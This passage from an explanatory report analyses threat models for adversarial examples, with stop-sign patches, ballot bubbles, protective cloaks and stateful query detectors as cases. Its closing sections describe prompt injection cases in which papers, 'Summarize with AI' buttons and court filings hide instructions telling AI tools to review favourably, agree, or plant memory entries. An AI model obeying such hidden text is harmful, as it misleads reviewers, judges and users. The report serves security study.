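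The same term meant something else in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which proposed a contest between attackers and defenders. Attackers could submit any picture, however bizarre, without starting from a given one, as long as every human judge agreed that it clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. This report calls this a content-constrained action space, although the proposal also uses the phrase "unconstrained adversaries". The contest's rule excludes coloured static that a model labels "bird", even though a thief could succeed with static that unlocked a phone.

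Another unnamed case is an attacker who may choose his own starting point but must then preserve its content. If he may start from any picture of a cat, he can submit any picture in C by choosing it and leaving it unchanged, so his action space is the content-constrained one. If he may start from any genuine photograph and make only undetectable changes, he can submit every genuine photograph, which is a large part of N. A threat model that limits the attacker to "invisible changes" therefore specifies very little about what he can submit unless it also states who chose the original. Gilmer and colleagues make a similar demand of anyone designing a defence against the troll, who can start from any forbidden picture.

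The standard rules, with their random starting point and fixed lp budget, do not exactly match any of the five spaces, but indistinguishable perturbation comes closest. If the budget is small enough, every permitted change lies inside I(x), but I(x) also contains many changes that exceed the budget. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a photograph by one pixel. People would hardly notice the shift, but the pixels along every sharp edge would take on the brightness of the other side. Where black meets white, that is a change of 1 in the l∞ norm, about 32 times the common budget of 8/255. Raising the budget to 1 would allow the shifted photograph, but it would also allow every other image.

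### What a defence over one space covers

A classifier that labels every input in a set correctly also labels every input in any subset correctly. A defence that held for all pictures of cats would therefore hold for every cropped, tinted or invisibly altered picture of a cat, but one that holds only for invisible changes may still fail on a cropped picture. Brown and colleagues point out, for example, that defending against small changes to all the pixels of a picture gives no protection against small rotations.

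If two spaces only partly overlap, a guarantee for one covers only the inputs it shares with the other. A classifier that made no mistakes on genuine-looking pictures would correctly label the cropped tabby and the unknown dog, but it might mislabel the tabby with the scribbled sofa.

Successful attacks carry over in the opposite direction, from smaller sets of allowed inputs to larger ones. An undetectable change also preserves content, so one that fools the classifier refutes any claim of robustness over P(x), C or U. Carlini and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue for testing under the standard rules.

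The nesting also lets readers check published results. Suppose researchers test a classifier on 100 photographs and find indistinguishable changes that fool it on 40 of them, so its robust accuracy is 60%. When they allow any content-preserving change, the attacker can still use the changes already found, so robust accuracy cannot rise above 60%. If the researchers report 70%, their second attack has missed errors that the first one found.

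Gilmer and colleagues call such a result hardness inversion and treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The attack may have searched for the best change in small steps and got stuck where no small step helped. Gilmer and colleagues found the same problem with other parts of the threat model, as when a paper reports more robustness against white-box attackers than against black-box ones, or against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. The absence of hardness inversion doesn't show that an evaluation is sound, because two weak attacks may give figures in the expected order that both greatly overestimate robustness.

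A defense that covers the largest space, U, must handle many inputs that have no correct label. A classifier that must choose between "cat" and "dog", for example, cannot be right about static. Brown and colleagues address this in their contest by letting a model abstain on any picture an attacker sends. The model loses only if it confidently gives the wrong label to a clear bird or bicycle. To stop defenders from winning with a model that always abstains, the rules require it to label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly. Whether abstaining is practical depends on the product. A photo filter could pass its doubtful cases to a human moderator, but a voice assistant that often declined to act would annoy its owner.

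Defenders can sometimes shrink the action space instead of improving the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues mention a voice assistant that notifies its user whenever it receives a command. If the user is at home, an attacker can no longer rely on a command going unnoticed, even if it sounds just like background noise. Similarly, a company that posts guards at a previously unattended face-recognition gate changes the attacker's action space from unconstrained to non-suspicious.

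### The people who see the input

The guards and the voice assistant's user are observers, people who see or hear the input or notice its effects. Whether an observer helps the attacker, opposes him or is neutral largely determines what the attacker's input has to look like.

The viewers of the illegal boxing stream collude with the attacker, in that they know he has altered the picture and don't mind. With their help, he could do much more than crop the video oddly. For example, he could mirror it and give them a player that flips it back. If they were willing to install a program to unscramble the stream, the version that passed the copyright system would not have to look like boxing at all. How much an attacker can change while "preserving content" therefore depends on how much work the audience will do.

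Neutral observers neither help nor oppose the attacker. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, someone wants to harass a person by posting compromising pictures of them on a social network, and has to get the pictures past an automated filter. People who come across the pictures must be able to clearly recognise the person in them, or the harassment fails, but the pictures may have visible borders or strange colours.

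Guards at a restricted area would oppose an attacker, as would the owner of a voice assistant who realised what was happening, so the input must not arouse their suspicion. How strict this constraint is depends on the setting. Earlier experiments used noises that people could not understand but devices took for commands. Follow-up experiments used ordinary recordings altered so slightly that they were 99% similar to the originals. Gilmer and colleagues ask how much less suspicious an altered recording would be than a short burst of unintelligible noise, and conclude that it depends on where the device is used.

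The voice-assistant scenario requires a non-suspicious input only if a person is in the room and the device stays silent, and Gilmer and colleagues admit that these assumptions may not hold in practice. If the house is empty, the attacker can play any sound, so his action space is unconstrained. The same is arguably true if the device confirms each command aloud, because an attacker who is willing to let people hear "the door is now unlocked" has little reason to disguise the sound that came before it.

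Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried to fit all five action spaces into one formula by replacing the observer with a function D, which they call a distinguisher and which has roughly the abilities of a person. It returns 1 for an input it takes to be adversarial and 0 for one it takes to be harmless. An attack is perfectly indistinguishable if

|Pr(D = 1 for an adversarial input) − Pr(D = 1 for a harmless input)| = 0.

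If guards stopped 12% of disguised visitors and 2% of everyone else, for instance, the difference would be 0.10. Fenaux and Kerschbaum regard zero as an ideal and define a weaker condition, stealth, for practical use. Their formula works well for hostile observers, who try to tell the two kinds of input apart. It fits the boxing audience poorly, because they could pick out the altered stream every time and would still watch it. To cover them, D would have to return 1 when the fight had become unwatchable, rather than when someone had tampered with the video.

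Some observers do not fit neatly into any of the three roles. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes an attacker who alters harmless pictures and spreads them on public websites. People unaware of the tampering include the pictures in requests to an AI service. A guard model, which screens inputs for dangerous content, wrongly flags the pictures as unsafe and blocks the requests. These people are in a sense helping the attacker, who needs them to carry his pictures to the target, but they are also his victims and would stop if they noticed the tampering. Since he has to avoid their suspicion, they count as hostile for the purpose of choosing an action space.

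### What the attacker can physically produce

The thief with the stolen phone has an unconstrained action space, but he can't submit just any input. He has to make an object and hold it in front of the phone, which takes a depth reading as well as a picture. Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical constraints, which describe what the attacker's tools can produce, as separate from the five action spaces, which describe what other people require of the input.

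An attacker who must physically produce his inputs can submit only those in S ∩ R, where S is his action space and R is the set of inputs he can produce. This limit can apply to any of the five spaces in the tabby photograph example. If the attacker has to show a print to a camera, for instance, R includes the cropped and scribbled versions but may not include a change of 1/255.

Comparisons between action spaces remain valid as long as R stays the same. For example, a camera that withstood every printed picture of a cat would also withstand every cropped print of one. When R changes, a larger action space no longer guarantees a larger set of inputs. A phone might resist every mask, photograph and sculpture a thief could hold up to it and still fail against someone who fed altered pixel values directly into its software, even if the changes were invisible. Anyone who claims that a defence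 covers "all inputs" therefore has to specify where the attacker's inputs enter the system.

### A face without a starting point

Disguises are a good test of the scheme because the attacker seems to have a starting point, his own face. Adding make-up or a prosthetic nose looks much like a perturbation. If we treat it as one, we should ask how much the disguised face differs from the bare face and whether it preserves the bare face's content.

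Gilmer and colleagues reject this reading. The cameras and guards at the restricted area do not see the attacker before he puts on the disguise, so they cannot compare his disguised face with his own. Even if the disguise makes him look thirty years older, the guards care only whether the face in front of them looks real. The disguise is therefore a non-suspicious input, and the attacker's own face matters only as a physical constraint, since it limits which disguises he can wear convincingly. The general test is whether the perceived distance between the original and the submitted input affects security.

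Small changes to the checkpoint change which inputs the attacker can submit. If the company removes the guards, his action space becomes unconstrained. If the guards stay and ask each visitor for an identity card, and the attacker has to show his own, they can compare his face with the photograph. He then has to start from his own bare face and fool the camera with a disguise that still looks like him. Such a disguise is a content-preserving perturbation.

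The most demanding version is a checkpoint that admits only people on a list of approved staff. The attacker must pass as one of them, and a guard may compare him with the staff photograph that the system brings up. Again, he doesn't need to look like himself, but his disguise must resemble a particular employee, so the closest category is a content-constrained input. Gilmer and colleagues expect such an attacker to prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise to specially patterned glasses that fool only the software. If the guard doesn't compare the faces, the glasses may be enough, provided they look like something a person would wear.

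## Does any real attack have to be invisible?

None of these disguises has to leave the attacker's face looking unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". A compelling example would have to be a real product, service or system in which a rule against detectable changes was realistic and captured the essence of the threat. They acknowledged that such an example might emerge later.

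Their claim is about what an attacker needs, which may be much less than he would like. Many attackers would gain from subtlety, for instance because they could deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But suppose that invisible changes get 20% of an attacker's pictures past a filter and visible changes get 90% past. If visibility is only a drawback for him, a defence that stops every invisible change still lets him get 90% past. Such a defence gives full protection only where invisibility is a hard constraint, such as when a person checks each picture against the original and any visible change would ruin the attack.

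### Would a simpler method do?

Papers on defences had justified the standard rules with examples such as altered stop signs, licence plates and cheques. For each one, Gilmer and colleagues ask whether a motivated attacker would choose an adversarial example over a method that involves no machine learning.

In the stop sign example, the attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. He can alter the sign as visibly as he likes, and the altered stop signs that researchers had tested in the physical world were easy to notice. He could also cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no expertise and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the makers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs even without an attacker.

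A driver who wants to avoid fines from traffic cameras has a better reason for subtlety, because police who stop him for something else may look at his plate. However, people can review the camera's photographs, and a motorist who receives someone else's fine can contest it in court. A plate that fools only the software would lead to such a review, and the reviewers could read it. Gilmer and colleagues expect the driver to prefer something that also defeats human reviewers, such as a covering that looks like mud.

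A forger who alters a cheque so that the bank's software reads a larger amount has the same problem. If a teller notices that the cheque image doesn't match the transaction, the bank will reverse the payment sooner, so traditional forgery may serve the forger better. In both cases, anyone who checks can still see the correct reading because the change is invisible.

The result of this test depends on how narrowly we define the attacker's goal. A bag over a stop sign endangers every driver, and the next passer-by may remove it. An attacker who wants only automated cars to miss the sign, while human drivers still stop, has a reason to prefer stickers. But even those stickers don't have to be invisible, because people could notice them and take them for graffiti.

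### Altered signs and commercial cars

Whether stickers are worth the effort also depends on how often they work. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested them on four recent car models. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five combinations of car and sign. For each combination, the researchers tried three published methods of hiding a sign from a camera and designed each attack against two publicly available recognition models, for a total of 30 black-box tests.

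The researchers put printed patches on real signs on the roof of a parking structure and drove each car past at 5 miles per hour in bright sunshine, three times per test. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time. In 28 of the 30 tests, they also displayed the altered sign on all three runs. In the other two tests, which both involved the same car and stop signs, the attack succeeded on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested their attacks on models the attacks had not been designed for.

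Part of the reason may be that most of the cars kept signs in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot, and three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work at every moment when the camera could detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the patch has an independent 90% chance at each, its overall chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Making the car register a sign that isn't there is easier because one detection is enough. Even a 10% chance at each of the ten moments gives the attacker about a 65% chance of success overall. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks to allow for memory, some with reported success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

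The study's three slow runs in good light are weak evidence of how the attacks would perform on a wet road at night, and the researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had released the code. The two successes also show that a particular car can be very vulnerable. Still, the patches were plainly visible and most of them failed, whereas a bag over the sign would presumably have worked on all four cars.

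Later research on signs has used both conspicuous and discreet patches. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two paper bars covered about 19% of a speed limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs, and versions trained with the proposed defence did so in 12. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines the patch to the edge of the sign and gives it natural-looking textures to make it less noticeable. Both papers tested recognition models rather than cars. A discreet patch may stay up longer, but the attack does not fail just because a driver notices the patch.

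### Ballots that look empty

Machine-read paper ballots are a more plausible setting for an attack that has to be invisible. In most of the United States, voters fill in a small oval, called a bubble, beside a candidate's name. A machine called a tabulator then scans the ballot and classifies each bubble as blank or marked. Researchers have proposed using machine learning for this step, partly because voters also leave ticks, crosses and stray pen marks.

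*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has compromised a ballot printing company. The attacker wants a bubble to look empty to the voter while the classifier counts it as a vote for the attacker's candidate. The paper assumes a white-box attacker because current voluntary guidelines for American voting equipment require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks.

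Visibility matters here because the voter handles the ballot before the machine does. If a bubble already looks filled in, voters may complain, and officials can withdraw the ballots. If the attacker alters only his own candidate's bubble, the voter can also compare it with the untouched bubbles beside it. The attacker cannot choose a bubble that is easier to alter, because officials decide the layout and every blank bubble is supposed to look the same.

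Even so, the requirement is slightly weaker than indistinguishability. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) requires that a voter who inspects the ballot not believe that someone has filled it in or tampered with it. A faint speckle that passes for poor printing would meet this requirement, although a careful observer could detect it. The attacker therefore has to produce a non-suspicious version of a given original, which in practice leaves little room for visible changes.

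### How a small success rate could decide a race

Suppose 10,000 people vote. The leading candidate gets 4,500 votes, her opponent gets 4,300, and 1,200 voters leave this race blank. That is 12%, about the share in Nevada's state legislative races in 2020. Every ballot carries an altered bubble for the opponent, and the classifier misreads 10% of these bubbles as marked. A misread bubble can have three effects:

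- On a blank ballot, it adds a vote for the opponent. This happens 120 times.
- On a ballot for the opponent, it changes nothing.
- On a ballot for the leader, it looks like a second vote in the same race, so the machine returns the ballot to the voter. This happens 450 times. If 30% of these voters submit the ballot again as it is, the leader loses 135 votes.

The opponent now wins by 4,420 votes to 4,365. Mahmood and colleagues also find that the result flips in a nearly identical case, although the vote shares they give imply that 19% of ballots are blank, not the 12% they state.

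With a success rate of 5%, the opponent would gain 60 votes and the leader would lose about 68. That would overturn a lead of 100 votes in 10,000, but not a lead of 200. Mahmood and colleagues list 776 state legislative races from 2020 in five closely contested states. Nine had margins below 1%, and 21 below 2%. A classifier that resists 95% of attacks would be far more robust than the best models on RobustBench, yet it could still give the wrong winner in a few of these races. A presidential race would be much harder to change, because almost everyone votes in it.

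Even if the mark were invisible, some of its effects would be noticeable. At a 10% success rate, the machine would return 450 ballots to the leader's supporters, all for the same fault in the same race, and at 5% it would return 225. Mahmood and colleagues expect suspicion if many voters have to ask for a new ballot more than once, which gives the attacker a reason to alter fewer ballots.

### What printing and scanning did to the attack

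Mahmood and colleagues trained six classifiers on images of bubbles. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), three convolutional networks, and two larger networks called Twins and CaiT. Their first attacks seemed to fail against some of these. The convolutional network ResNet-20 still classified 64% of the test bubbles correctly when the attacker could change every pixel by any amount, which should have been impossible. The network was so confident that the computer rounded the gradient to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow. When the attack used a different loss function, the network got every bubble wrong, even at the smallest budget they tried, 4/255.

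They then printed altered blank bubbles on an office laser printer and scanned them. Such a printer reproduces grey with patterns of black dots, so the scans came out darker and noisier than the originals. This lowered accuracy even on unaltered bubbles, to between 75% and 86% for the four classifiers they list. Software that removes the printing noise restored most of the accuracy but may also have removed some of the attack.

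The researchers judged changes within an l∞ budget of 16/255 to be invisible on paper. At that budget, all six classifiers misread every altered blank bubble in digital form. After printing and scanning, the SVM still misread all of them and CaiT misread 86%, but Twins misread 16%, ResNet-20 4%, and the other two convolutional networks none. The SVM would be a poor choice for an election even without an attack, because it also misread 15% of the unaltered blank bubbles after printing.

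### The panel of six experts

Kamal and colleagues showed six election security experts printed bubbles with six kinds of change at increasing strengths, and each expert named a strength they considered undetectable. The researchers adopted the most common answer for each kind of change. They printed and scanned 1,000 bubbles for each combination of six kinds of change, six strengths and four classifiers, for a total of 144,000 samples.

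The table gives robust accuracy before and after printing for the three most effective kinds of change overall. The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled, so a score near 50% usually means the classifier misread the altered blank bubbles but still read the filled ones correctly.

| Classifier | l∞ limit of 16/255 | l1 limit of 20 | l2 limit of 2 |
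|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 0.0% → 100.0% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0.0% → 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 (convolutional) | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 97.1% | 0.0% → 98.9% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% |

Printing almost completely protected ResNet-20, which scored 97.6% on unaltered printed bubbles, but barely helped CaiT. Changes with an l2 limit were at least as effective as any other kind against all four classifiers in digital form, but on paper, changes with an l1 limit did the most damage to every classifier except the SVM. A test on digital images alone would therefore have ranked both the classifiers and the attacks incorrectly.

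The figures for CaiT need correcting because the researchers pooled the experts' answers across all four classifiers. For l∞ changes designed against CaiT, no expert accepted more than 8/255, half the limit in the table. At 8/255, CaiT's robust accuracy on paper was 97.0%, compared with 54.0% at the table's limit. For l1 changes, no expert accepted more than 4, and accuracy at that strength was 74.6%. The experts disagreed more about l2 changes, but even at a strength of 1, the lowest that any of them named, accuracy was only 81.3%. If all the errors at that strength were on blank bubbles, CaiT misread about 37% of the blank bubbles. The attack on CaiT is therefore weaker than the table suggests, but still strong enough to matter in a close race.

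Kamal and colleagues also calculate how altered ballots would change an election. If the leader has a share p of all ballots and a lead of Δ, and a share c of the ballots carries an altered bubble, her expected lead becomes

Δ − c(1 + Δ − p).

In the example race, each altered ballot would reduce the lead by 0.57 votes on average if the classifier misread every altered bubble and officials discarded every ballot with two votes. In the printed results, CaiT came close to misreading every altered bubble at the pooled limits, but ResNet-20 did not.

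### How far the ballot case goes

Neither study tested a tabulator that is in use. No manufacturer had a machine certified under the guidelines that require disclosure when Mahmood and colleagues wrote, so they chose classifiers to cover a range of possible designs. The attack could also be more effective with a commercial press, which adds less noise than an office printer and might preserve more of it.

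A hand count would defeat the attack. In a risk-limiting audit, officials count a sample of paper ballots by hand to check whether the reported winner won. An auditor will count a bubble that looks empty as empty, so the better the attacker hides his marks, the more reliably a hand count gives the true result. The forger with the altered cheque faces the same difficulty. Mahmood and colleagues have their attacker aim for a winning margin of 0.5% because closer results often trigger a hand recount. They add that an audit can reveal a wrong outcome without revealing its cause.

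The ballot attacker might also have simpler methods. Over the past two decades, researchers have found many weaknesses in voting machines unrelated to adversarial examples, including unprotected ports and badly designed cryptography. An attacker with access to the machines might prefer one of these, but one with access only to the printing company would have fewer options, because voters could see most kinds of misprint. For the second attacker, near-invisibility is close to a hard constraint, which makes this a much better example than the stop sign. But Gilmer and colleagues asked for a real system, and so far the vulnerable tabulator is hypothetical.

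### Why lp norms measure visibility badly

The experts' answers also show a problem with the standard rules, because the same l∞ budget of 16/255 was too visible for all six experts when the changes were designed against CaiT and acceptable to all six when they were designed against ResNet-20. Every expert set a limit of 8/255 or lower in the first case and 16/255 or higher in the second. An l∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change but not the pattern the changes form, and Mahmood and colleagues had noticed clearly visible artefacts in the changes designed against CaiT.

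To measure the one-pixel shift mentioned earlier, suppose a grey-scale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has vertical stripes four pixels wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). Moving all the stripes one pixel to the right changes one column in each of the eight stripes, or 8 × 32 = 256 pixels. Each of these pixels changes by 1, so the l2 norm of the change is √256 = 16. The table compares this with two other changes to the same picture.

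| Change | l0 | l2 | l∞ | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stripes by one pixel | 256 | 16 | 1 | The same stripes in almost the same place |
| Swap black and white inside a square of 16 by 16 pixels | 256 | 16 | 1 | A large square where the stripes don't line up |
| Make black pixels lighter and white pixels darker by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.03 | Slightly less contrast |

The first two changes are the same size in every norm, so any budget in these norms that allows the subtle shift also allows the obvious square. The mismatch between size and visibility is greater when the stripes are only one pixel wide. Moving them by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest possible change in each of these norms, with an l2 norm of 32.

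Gilmer and colleagues make the same point with photographs that are equally far from an original in the l2 norm but look very different. They add that detection depends on how long people look and whether they have a reason to search for differences. A voter in a hurry may miss a speckle that an election expert would notice. Some defences replace lp norms with measures based on human perception, which may better match what people notice. But a single distance cannot account for who is looking and for how long.

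### Pictures that protect their owners

Some people who alter a picture want it to look unchanged for their own benefit. A protective cloak is a subtle change that someone makes to a photograph or artwork before publishing it, to stop, for example, a face-recognition system from matching the face or an image generator from imitating the style. The owner who applies the cloak is the attacker in the threat model. Some cloaks are a form of poisoning, and only those that target an already trained model are adversarial examples.

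Cloaks fit the standard rules better than the stop sign does. The owner wants to publish this particular picture, so he cannot switch to an easier one, and keeping it offline, the simplest alternative, would defeat his purpose. But he decides how much change to accept. Friends looking at a holiday photograph have no original to compare it with, and he may accept some visible grain if he badly wants to avoid identification, while an illustrator who sells prints may accept none. For most owners, the action space is content-preserving perturbation with a limit on quality that they set themselves. It is indistinguishable perturbation only for those who would rather not publish the picture than publish it with a detectable change.

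The owner also has to act first. Once other people have copied the picture, he cannot strengthen the cloak on their copies, but developers can keep changing their models. An owner who needs lasting protection therefore has a reason to accept a more visible change from the start.

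## What do deniability and persistence change for the defender?

Many attackers care about persistence, which is how long an attack stays usable before the defender detects and blocks it. Some also care about deniability, which is the ability to pass the attack off as an accident or as something legitimate if they are found out. Both help an attacker, but an attack can succeed without either.

### Benefits that come in degrees

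An attack can be visible and still deniable. Anyone can see mud on a number plate, but the driver has a good excuse in winter. The excuse is weaker after a dry month, and he has almost none the third time the same officer stops him. A carefully hidden change can be impossible to deny once someone finds it, because accidents rarely produce one.

How much an attacker will give up for deniability and persistence depends on his situation. The man who streams tonight's boxing match needs his altered video to stay up for one evening, while someone who uploads a pirated film wants it to stay up for months. A spammer with a false name and a disposable account doesn't need deniability. The thief who holds a mask up to a stolen phone has neither benefit, because he has no innocent explanation and no further use for the trick once the phone unlocks. He attacks anyway, so a defender who prepares only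 for deniable or repeatable attacks will miss him.

### Attacks that last and effects that last

The Persistence tactic in MITRE's ATLAS, by contrast, covers effects that remain in a system after the attack. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* gives an example from February 2026, when Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. The instructions were meant to add the company to the memory of the user's AI assistant.

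If Microsoft blocked every such button, the attack would no longer be usable, but any planted entries would stay in people's assistants until someone deleted them. By contrast, the same spam wording may get past a filter for a year without leaving a trace in the filter, so blocking the input is enough to stop it. From here on, "persistence" means how long an attack stays usable.

### When a weaker attack achieves more

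A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what persistence can be worth. Suppose each use of an attack succeeds with probability s, and after each use the defender detects the attack and blocks it for good with probability d. The attacker always gets a first use. He gets a second with probability 1 − d, a third with probability (1 − d)², and so on. His expected number of uses is

1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d,

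and his expected number of successes is s/d.

| Attack | s | d | Expected successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 91% |
| Subtle | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 90% |
| Subtle, after the defender halves s | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 78% |
| Subtle, after the defender raises d | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 59% |

A spammer who earns money from every delivered message should prefer the subtle attack, even though it fails 70% of the time. The defender can respond by making the classifier harder to fool, which lowers s, or by getting better at noticing attacks, which raises d. Doubling d would help as much as halving s. The last row looks better than the third because it multiplies d by six, which may be realistic if nobody had looked for the attack before.

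The ranking changes for an attacker who needs only one success. He keeps trying until he succeeds or is blocked, so his chance of success is s/(s + (1 − s)d), shown in the last column. The crude attack is slightly better than the subtle one by this measure, and it works on the first attempt nine times out of ten. A burglar at a door with face recognition has little reason to be subtle if he can leave before anyone responds.

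The calculation also assumes that detection comes too late to stop the use that triggered it. If the defender can stop that use too, expected successes fall to s(1 − d)/d, which is 0.1 for the crude attack and 5.7 for the subtle one. The crude attacker's chance of succeeding at least once drops from 91% to 9%. Against crude attacks, a guard who catches a disguised visitor at the door is therefore much more useful than one who finds him on a recording the next day.

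The better choice of attack also depends on how much time the attacker has. An attacker with only three attempts expects 1.0 successes from the crude attack and 0.86 from the subtle one, which overtakes it on the fourth attempt. A spammer who can send 1,000 messages before the defender reacts would get about 900 through with the crude attack and 300 with the subtle one.

Finally, s and d may change with use. Successful attacks can produce complaints, as when a machine returns hundreds of ballots for the same fault, and those complaints raise d. A block also may not be final, because the attacker may be able to switch to a different attack. An attacker with ten different crude attacks can expect ten successes in total, more than the subtle attack gives him.

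### Who moves first

A proactive defence must hold against attacks the defender has not yet seen, while a reactive defence may adapt after seeing them. Gilmer and colleagues take this distinction from Biggio, Fumera and Roli, and use it to explain why the order of play matters so much.

The earlier spam filter blocks messages that score 4 or more, with 3 points for "discount" and 2 for "watch". If a spammer always replaces the letter "o" with a zero, the filter's developers can collect his messages and retrain the filter to give "disc0unt" 3 points as well. His offer of a "disc0unt watch" then scores 5, and the filter blocks it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the defender can do this whenever the attacker's procedure doesn't depend on the defender's model. Such a procedure defines a fixed distribution of inputs, so the defender can sample from it and train on the samples.

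Suppose the spammer instead tries different spellings until one gets through. This produces "disc0unt" against the original filter and might produce "d1scount" against the retrained one. The messages change each time the developers retrain, so their examples always come from the previous round and there is no fixed distribution to learn. White-box attacks on image classifiers also change when the model is retrained, because the attacker computes them from the model's parameters.

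Research on detecting adversarial images ran into this problem. Several papers proposed statistical tests to detect the adversarial examples of the time, and Carlini and Wagner then broke many of them with attacks designed to pass the tests. Gilmer and colleagues think clearer rules might have avoided this cycle. The tests failed as proactive defences but might still have had some merit as reactive ones, a possibility that Carlini and Wagner did not discuss.

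When the game repeats, a reactive defence can be useful without being perfect. A filter that learns each new spelling within an hour still lets some spam through, but it forces the spammer to keep finding new spellings and may make the campaign unprofitable. Gilmer and colleagues praise a spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed to withstand deliberate misspellings. The filter would still make errors in the worst case, but it countered a trick that spammers commonly used. A reactive defence does much less for the owner of the stolen phone, because the thief needs to get in only once.

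### Recognising an attack by its queries

A defender may be able to react before an attack succeeds. Black-box attackers often need thousands of queries (the median was 11,550 in the easiest case Ilyas and colleagues tested), and these tend to be slight variations on one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes keeping a history of queries and looking for sequences that suggest someone is constructing an adversarial example. The defence is stateful because its response depends on earlier queries as well as the current one.

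*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design of a stateful defense. The defense extracts features from each query, chosen so that similar pictures have similar features, and compares them with the features of stored queries. If the similarity to any stored query exceeds a threshold, the defender can reject the query or ban the account. Setting the threshold is difficult because honest users also send similar pictures, such as several shots of the same dog.

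Chen and colleagues' detector compares each query with its k nearest neighbours in the query history. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises it for resetting after every detection, so that it catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries. For example, if the detector needs 50 similar queries to raise an alarm and then clears its history, an attack with 11,550 queries raises 231 alarms. An attacker who opens a new account after each ban could still finish with about 231 accounts. How serious an obstacle this is depends on whether each account requires an email address or a verified credit card.

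*Blacklight* introduced a detector that could handle larger datasets. By 2023, defences of this kind had reduced the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. That result does not guarantee protection against attackers who adapt to the detector. Chen and colleagues had already introduced an adaptive attack, called query blinding, in the paper that proposed their own defence. They designed it to get past defences that look for suspicious sequences of queries. An attacker might also make successive queries less alike, but would probably need more of them.

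*AdvQDet* (2024), which proposes a later detector, calls the need for many similar queries an inherent weakness of query-based attacks. Other attackers don't share this weakness. An attacker who designs adversarial examples on his own model may send only the finished image, and one who uploads unrelated photographs until one gets through leaves a history with no obvious pattern. But copying the defender's model first can leave traces, because some copying methods also send slightly altered versions of earlier queries.

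### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Deniability became a practical question in 2025, when Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that researchers had hidden instructions in their own papers. It found 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review, that told AI tools to review them favourably. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Some peer reviewers give the papers they review to a large language model (LLM) such as ChatGPT. The hidden text was white or microscopically small, so a human reader would not notice it but an LLM could read it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

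*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 such papers. Ten contained only a demand for a positive review, three told the LLM to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three set out the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Lin considers 18 a lower bound, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit for review and remove them before posting the paper publicly. Many of the instructions had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

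After the hidden instructions came to light, one author, a professor at KAIST in South Korea, called the practice unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of one paper, The Decoder reported. Another, at Waseda University in Japan, defended it as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use A.I.", quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. A third author, interviewed for the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), began using hidden instructions after a rejection he blamed on an LLM-written review.

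The Waseda defence is partly plausible, because many publishers forbade reviewers to use LLMs and the hidden text could not affect a reviewer who did not use one. Confalonieri, Conti and Apruzzese (2025) also distinguish three threat models for hidden instructions in papers, not all of which involve malicious intent. But Lin points out that a genuine trap would not benefit the author. For instance, it could tell the LLM to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without improving the score. All the instructions Lin found favoured the author. Satoshi Tanaka, an expert on research integrity at Kyoto Pharmaceutical University, called the Waseda explanation a "poor excuse", according to infoDOCKET's *Hidden AI Prompts in Academic Papers Spark Concern About Research Integrity* (2025).

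A litigant in Connecticut tried a similar defence in 2026, after hiding instructions in his court filings that told AI systems to agree with him. He called this an "audit" of whether the court used AI. The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reports that a court employee became suspicious of odd gaps in the documents. The judge replied that Connecticut's courts do not use AI to process filings, but that this did not excuse him, and barred him from filing online.

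### How conferences responded

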